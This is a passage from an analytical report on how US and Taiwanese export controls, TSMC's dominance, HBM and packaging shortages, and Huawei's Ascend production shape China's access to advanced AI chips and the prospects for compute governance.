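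The announcement left out the changes for foundries, which may matter as much to Chinese chip designers. A foundry can no longer overcome the presumption with its own check, or with one by an approved OSAT company, if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another country of concern. The same applies if either is in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Lee says the wider list is meant to stop Chinese investors from ordering AI chips through front companies in Southeast Asia. It also affects genuine Singaporean designers, which now need BIS approval or a licence for chips they could previously have had made after a simple check.

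A mainland Chinese designer can now overcome the presumption only by becoming an approved designer, and no mainland firm has done so. In practice, mainland designers therefore need a licence for every advanced logic chip they order abroad.

The rule also rescinded most of a January 2025 framework for licensing AI chips worldwide, but it kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster notes. A foundry therefore cannot avoid American jurisdiction by sending the chips to another country first.

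### TSMC stops the orders

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that TSMC ordered a halt to affected production at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtains a US licence. Chinese designers can generally still use its 28 and 40 nm processes, as long as their chips don't need high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. These conditions go further than the presumption, which does not cover 28 nm chips. TSMC has good reason to be cautious after the Huawei case. It is also examining customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries in Taiwan, Europe or the United States.

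Another source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process until the day the rule took effect, although Reuters could not verify how they had arranged it. Moving to older processes would be a serious setback, since by Khan's 2021 estimates AI computing costs at least five times as much on 28 nm chips as on 5 nm chips. Most of these designers will presumably turn to Chinese fabs instead.

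Samsung has also stopped some shipments. Its Chinese customers include ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Kunlun, the AI chip business of the search company Baidu, according to *Samsung and TSMC halt some shipments of advanced chips to China* (Park, 2026), which recounts *Financial Times* reporting. The volume of chips affected is not known.

The rule also affects products that have little to do with AI, because designers now use the 16 nm generation for many ordinary chips. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (Morales, 2026) lists smartphones, televisions and cars among the products at risk. Previously, a foundry could ship a phone processor without a licence if a check showed that it was not an AI chip, but it can no longer do this for Chinese designers.

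Park reports that an industry source expected Washington to grant licences for consumer phone chips but warned that the delays could seriously disrupt production. *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026), citing *Nikkei Asia*, reports that TSMC also put shipments to several non-Chinese designers on hold while it reviewed their compliance.

Khan warned in 2021 about this harm to civilian trade, which is much harder to justify for a car chip than for a data-centre processor. BIS could reduce it by licensing phone and car chips quickly, or by restoring the foundry check for chips far below the transistor limit. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. China has warned the United States of retaliation, according to a headline in The Straits Times.

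### Taiwan's own controls

All of these rules depend on decisions in Washington. Under Khan's option 6A, Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips, would control them itself. It has taken some steps in this direction. In June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC to its list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese companies need a government permit to supply them. Like the American rule of 2020, that measure names particular customers, so it would not by itself cover an order from an unlisted designer.

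Taiwan's plan to criminalise unauthorised exports of AI chips would go further, because it covers the product as well as the buyer. Taiwanese prosecutors could pursue a case without waiting for BIS, and the ban could stay in place if a future American government relaxed its own. But prosecutors would find it as hard as BIS does to prove what a chip can do and who will eventually use it.

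## How much leverage the concentration gives in 2026

Washington and Taipei can both stop TSMC from supplying a Chinese customer, and the customer would have few other places to go. Figures more recent than CSET's show how few companies still supply each input:

| Input | Main suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry work, all nodes (second quarter of 2026) | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC | 72.5%, 5.9%, 5.4% |
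| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC | almost 90% of capacity |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | almost all leading American AI chips |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | SK Hynix and Micron; Samsung | close to 80%; about 20% |
| EUV lithography tools | ASML | 100% |

The foundry shares are TrendForce estimates, reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) and Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These shares include chips made on old nodes, so they understate TSMC's share of AI chip production. The figures for leading-edge capacity, packaging and memory come from *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

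### Why packaging and memory limit output

In 2021 Khan and colleagues rated assembly, testing and packaging as the segment with the lowest barriers to entry, though they noted its growing importance. The rating fits ordinary packaging, where a company mounts a die in a casing, but packaging an AI chip is closer to fabrication. TSMC's CoWoS method puts the processor dies and memory stacks on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon with dense copper wiring that carries thousands of connections between them.

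Making the memory requires similar precision. Manufacturers etch vertical channels through each memory die, fill them with copper, grind the dies thin, and bond eight or twelve of them into a stack. A fault late in the process can waste a whole package of good parts.

A surplus of one input cannot make up for a shortage of another:

finished chips = smallest of (processor dies / dies per chip, HBM stacks / stacks per chip, packages TSMC can assemble)

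3 nm wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM were all in short supply going into 2026. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in November 2025 that demand for 3 nm wafers was three times what the company could supply. Nvidia had booked more than half of TSMC's CoWoS output for 2026. The three memory makers had sold all the HBM they could make in 2026, and new HBM fabs at SK Hynix and Micron will not reach mass production until at least 2027. HBM was perhaps the tightest limit as of late 2025, according to Epoch AI.

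### What China can make

CSET's forecast for lithography has held up so far. In 2021, Khan and colleagues put commercial Chinese EUV tools at least a decade away, and Epoch AI, in a 2026 study of Huawei's AI chips, thinks such tools are unlikely before 2030.

SMIC has nevertheless advanced well beyond the 14 nm process on which it made 6,000 wafers a month. Its latest process, N+3, matches the density of TSMC's N6, a 7 nm-class process, according to *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). SMIC does this without EUV by printing a single layer in several passes, which is slower and costs more. N+3 is still only half as dense as the process TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

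Estimates of China's capacity at 7 nm and below differ by a factor of three or more. TrendForce, relaying a *Nikkei* report from February 2026, puts it at less than 20,000 wafers a month, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast 60,000 for SMIC alone in 2026 and called that conservative. A second foundry, Hua Hong, may add several thousand by the end of the year, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

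SMIC's yields are less certain still. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* describes them as well below TSMC's, and cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC's wafers take about eight months to become finished Ascend chips, against three months for similar nodes at TSMC. Large dies make low yields worse, because each one has more area in which a defect can fall:

yield of large die = (yield of small die)^(large area / small area)

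Epoch AI illustrates this by supposing that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone processors work. Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 mm² each. At the same defect density, 0.7^(400/137), or 35%, of those dies would work. About 143 fit on a wafer, so a wafer would yield around 50 good dies, enough for 25 chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, which at that rate would take about 3,500 wafers a month, not counting packaging losses. Even the low capacity estimate is higher than that, although phone chips and other designers' chips also need wafers.

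Memory is the tighter limit. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, up from 800,000 in 2025:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The total matches the shipments Huawei expected, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. In 2025, Bloomberg reported a smaller plan of up to 1.6 million dies, or about 800,000 two-die chips, according to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*. The smuggling figures are speculative because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

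Epoch AI measures the computing power of these chips in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that first shipped in 2022. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million, or 6% on the estimate most favourable to Huawei. The measure doesn't account for Nvidia's better software, which probably widens the gap, or Huawei's skill at linking hundreds of chips into one system, which narrows it.

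HBM has so far mattered more as a chokepoint than Khan and colleagues expected memory to. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks in late 2024, before US controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028 would raise its output to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

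### Chips for China from the same factory

Nvidia can sell China better chips than Huawei makes, but it needs TSMC to produce them. TSMC's 5, 4 and 3 nm lines share 85–90% of their tools, so producing wafers for Chinese buyers uses capacity that could serve American buyers.

The US government addressed this competition in its January 2026 rule on H200-class chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from American users of similar or better chips. Shipments of a product to China cannot exceed half of its shipments to American users. An independent laboratory must also test samples in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must pass through the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff, before going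 to China.

The certification is hard to check. Nvidia knows its own orders, but only TSMC and the memory makers know what they would otherwise produce with the capacity Nvidia uses for China. IFP wants BIS to ask them directly.

IFP estimated how many chips the rule could let through. Nvidia had sold about 4.3 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2025. IFP assumed that about half were H200s and that three-quarters of those went to the United States, which puts the cap at about 787,500 chips. It set the upper limit at one million, including a few from AMD, to allow for sales missing from the data. It calculated that one million chips would give Chinese AI companies about four times the computing power China could produce itself in 2026.

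That multiple depends on what counts as Chinese production. An H200 has the same processing power as an H100, so a million H200s would only slightly exceed Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei. If only Ascends with Chinese HBM count, the multiple is about eight.

The loss to American buyers is easier to calculate. An H200 needs six HBM stacks and a B200 needs eight of the same type, so the memory for 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. A B200 is about 2.3 times as powerful as an H200. For each H200 that China gains, the United States would lose about 1.7 H200s' worth of computing power (0.75 × 2.3).

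This is the maximum loss, since it assumes that memory makers cannot increase output at all. It probably applies, at least in part, to the 250,000 H200s made between January and early March 2026, but not to the 700,000 that Nvidia reportedly had in stock in late 2025. Nvidia then reportedly halted H200 production while it waited for Chinese import approval, and moved the capacity to Rubin chips for American customers. It restarted H200 production later in March.

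### What reached China

Far fewer chips seem to have reached mainland China than the rule allowed. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. At the reported price of $27,000 each, those sales would equal about 90,000 H200s. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, did not explain the halt.

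By early November, Beijing was holding back most of the supply of H200s. About 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong without approval to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, Tom's Hardware, 2026).

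The sales and stockpile figures are hard to reconcile. At $27,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost about $16 billion, far more than Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter. Nvidia may not have recorded many of the chips as sold, or may have sold some before that quarter.

Chinese companies still want the chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, or roughly $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. But Washington gains little influence over Beijing by allowing the sales if Beijing does not want its companies to depend on the chips.

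### American reliance on Taiwan

A war or blockade that stopped TSMC's Taiwanese fabs would hurt American AI companies most. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, the next year's chips would provide about one and a half times as much computing power as all the chips sold before them, and the world would lose nearly all of that new computing power in a year without TSMC.

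Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate that China's economy as a whole is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as that of the United States. The estimate traces chips through the goods that industries buy from one another, and China's higher exposure probably reflects how many chips its factories build into other products.

TSMC is investing heavily in several fabs in Arizona and others in Japan and Germany, but most of its facilities are still in Taiwan. The Arizona fabs remove only part of the dependence, because the dies they make still need HBM and advanced packaging. Intel, the obvious American alternative, already sells its own Panther Lake processors made on 18A, its newest process, but all the leading American AI chips that IFP compared rely on TSMC for fabrication. Intel's foundry business therefore gives the designers of those chips little protection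 now.

### Counting chips

Concentration could also help governments regulate AI at home through compute governance, which means controlling or monitoring computing hardware. A government can ask TSMC how many AI chips it made and for whom, but it cannot easily find out who has copied an algorithm. Khan proposed in 2021 that companies report the buyers of AI chips.

Parts of such a system now exist. Foundries send BIS quarterly reports on some customers, and the January 2026 rule requires exporters to list their Chinese customers' remote users in China, Russia and several other countries. Some governments also impose requirements on AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and these requirements only work if someone can measure the computing power used.

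AI chips are easiest to count close to the factory. Epoch AI used company reports and other records to estimate that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Chips are much harder to track after they are sold, because buyers can resell them. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of all the computing power in the country. The true figure could be as low as 290,000 or as high as 1.6 million.

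Epoch AI also leaves out chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. The November 2026 rule requires licences for only the largest of these rentals. A Chinese company could still spread its work across several rentals below the threshold, though that would be inconvenient for training a large model.

Weaker chips matter too if companies buy enough of them. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a total list price of more than $35 billion. That is over fourteen times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in the quarter to October. The cards comply with the export limits, so a register that covered only restricted chips would not include them.

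The number of chips is also a poor measure of how much work they can do. Epoch AI notes that each processor in the same Nvidia system generated 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) per second with one software package and 9,228 with another. More efficient algorithms have a similar effect, so any fixed limit on hardware permits more capable AI every year. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and a lower limit would apply to many more ordinary users.

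### Do the controls speed up Chinese substitution?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, objected in 2025 that export controls cut American chipmakers' revenue and speed up China's shift to its own chips. Flynn had worried in 2020 that controlling chips before equipment would have this effect.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main supplier of AI computing power, measured by rated performance, and attributes the change to a pause in official Nvidia exports. Having more customers helps Huawei improve its software, which is a serious weakness. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia.

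But Huawei cannot make up every sale that Nvidia loses. It already has more demand than it can meet, and memory and, increasingly, chip performance hold it back. Controls on HBM and lithography tools affect both. Allowing more Nvidia sales would therefore give Chinese companies more computing power now, while probably doing little to reduce Huawei's output.

The loss of revenue is also smaller than it looks while TSMC and the memory makers are sold out. At the reported Chinese price, 100,000 H200s would bring in $2.7 billion. Their memory could instead go into 75,000 B200s, which would bring in the same revenue at $36,000 each. Epoch AI puts the price of the newer B300 at roughly $40,000. The objection is stronger for H200s already in stock, which Nvidia cannot turn into other chips, and it would become stronger for new chips if the shortage ended.

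In the longer term, income from a protected home market could help pay for the factories that China lacks. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to go from using 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Beijing's limits on H200 imports suggest that it would support domestic suppliers even if Washington relaxed its controls, although years of American restrictions have given it good reason to. Even in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12–18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.
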